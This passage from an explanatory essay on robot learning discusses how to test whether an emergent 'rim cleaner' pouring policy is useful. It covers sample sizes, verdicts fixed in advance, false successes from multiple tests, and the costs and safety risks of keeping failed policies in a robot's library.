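- the rim-cleaning policy with an empty glass, which shows whether any cleaning comes from the water or from scraping

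One configuration in the sweep had "rim cleaner" as its only label. The researcher retrains it with new seeds, excludes the original three policies, and keeps every new one, including any that pour normally.

The groups here are independent, not matched pairs, so the earlier sample-size formula needs twice the multiplier. The number of training runs in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

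where $s$ is now the standard deviation between runs in the same group. If a pilot gives $s$ = 11 percentage points and a difference of 10 points would matter, each group needs 19 runs, so 20 is a sensible number.

Every policy then runs the same 50 trials, which differ by small random changes in the container's position, the amount of water and the pattern of residue. If results vary by 20 points from trial to trial, 50 trials are enough to estimate each policy's average to within about 3 points, which is small compared with the differences between seeds. The three learned groups need 3,000 trials, the empty-glass test 1,000 and the hand-written controller 50. At ten seconds each, the trials take about 11 hours of simulated time.

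The researcher should write down the possible verdicts in advance.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the advantage over ordinary pouring lies entirely below 10 points | The behaviour is not a useful rim cleaner |
| The hand-written controller removes at least as much residue | The behaviour has no practical value as a direct method |
| Cleaning is as good with an empty glass | The robot is scraping the rim, not rinsing it |
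| Fewer than half of the 20 policies beat the average pouring policy by 10 points | The reward doesn't reliably produce a rim cleaner, though one saved policy might still work |
| The interval includes both 0 and 10 points | The test is inconclusive and needs more seeds |

The policy would probably fail, because the glass did not follow the rim around in the published example. If the water reaches only 60 degrees of the circle, rinsing can remove at most a sixth of the residue spread evenly around it. A controller that traces the circle should easily do better.

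The rim-cleaning behaviour could still be useful as a starting point. To find out, the researcher continues training the 20 rim-cleaning policies and the 20 pouring policies with $C$ as the reward, and counts the steps each needs to remove 80% of the residue. If the rim-cleaning policies need fewer steps, or pass the direct test, the researcher should test a few of them on a real arm, using real containers coated with a dye that shows up in photographs.

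### Naming the use after seeing the behaviour

Suppose the policy fails and someone points out that it rinsed one spot rather well. That may be true, but it is a new claim that needs to be tested in new trials, because the idea came from the results of the original ones.

Almost any movement resembles some job. Van Buuren and colleagues propose that their "watering" behaviour could water plants, rinse surfaces or spread cleaning agents, but these jobs have different requirements. Each plant needs roughly the right amount of water, a rinsed surface has to end up clean, and a cleaning agent has to cover an area evenly. The video doesn't show which of these requirements the behaviour meets. A researcher who tries all three jobs and reports the best result has given the behaviour three chances to look useful.

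The chance of a false success grows quickly with the number of tests. If a useless behaviour has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. The researcher can keep the overall chance of a false success near 5% by requiring $p$ < 0.0025 on each test.

The choice of comparison can be just as misleading. An ordinary pouring policy aims for the middle of the container, so almost any policy that wets the rim will clean it better. A hand-written rim-cleaning policy is a much fairer baseline, but a researcher who chooses the baseline after seeing the behaviour may not think of it.

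It is fine to get the idea for a use from watching a video, and most of the interesting uses will probably be found that way. The researcher then has to fix the task, the measure and the comparisons before running new trials. Alternatively, before the sweep begins, the researcher can list tasks that people need done, then test every unusual policy on all of them. This is more work, but it also shows how many behaviours were useful for none of the tasks.

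### Is it worth keeping policies that failed?

In arguing for keeping failed policies, van Buuren and colleagues add that looking for new skills this way takes fairly little extra training time, because most of the training was still spent on the intended task. This is not evidence that the skills found are useful. Nobody has yet measured how often a failed policy from such a sweep helps with a later task.

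The decision comes down to a comparison of expected costs. Keeping a policy pays if

$$p\,S > c_{\text{storage}} + c_{\text{testing}} + c_{\text{risk}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that it proves useful for a later task and $S$ is the training time or money it would then save.

Storage hardly matters for small policies. A network with 200,000 parameters takes up less than a megabyte, so all 75 policies from a sweep like the one in the pouring study would fit on a memory stick.

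Testing whether an old policy suits a new task can take much longer. Fifty trials of ten seconds take just over eight minutes if they run in real time. The football robot's scoring skill took 158 hours to train, so a stored policy that halved this would save 79 hours, and testing stored policies would save time overall as long as more than about one in 570 helped. The TARS-inspired robot learned to move in under 15 minutes. Halving that would save less time than the test takes, so training from scratch is quicker.

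The risks depend on what can run the policy. A policy that is only stored on a disk is harmless, but if a higher-level controller can call it from a library, the robot might start watering next to a power socket, or shake a glass of hot liquid because the policy is labelled "mixing". Policies trained without an effort penalty may also push the motors past safe limits. Kim's experiments show that trying out stored behaviours on a damaged robot can leave it worse off than leaving it alone.

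These drawbacks are a reason to save the policy file but not yet let the robot use it. The researcher should also save the reward weights, the seed, the simulator version and measurements of the movement, so that someone can search the measurements for a behaviour such as "pours outside the container" instead of trusting a label. The policy should enter the robot's library only after it passes a test on a named task with the real motor limits enforced. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* applies part of this idea during training, by limiting the robot to a hand-defined set of safe states and adding skills to the repertoire only from those states.

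If testing time is short, the order of testing matters. Groth and colleagues chose saved policies at random within each period and still found that the period made a difference, but they consider it an open question which behaviours are worth keeping. A reasonable rule is to start with the policies whose measured movements are closest to what the new task needs. For rinsing a sink, those would be policies that spread liquid widely, regardless of how they were labelled when they failed to fill a glass.
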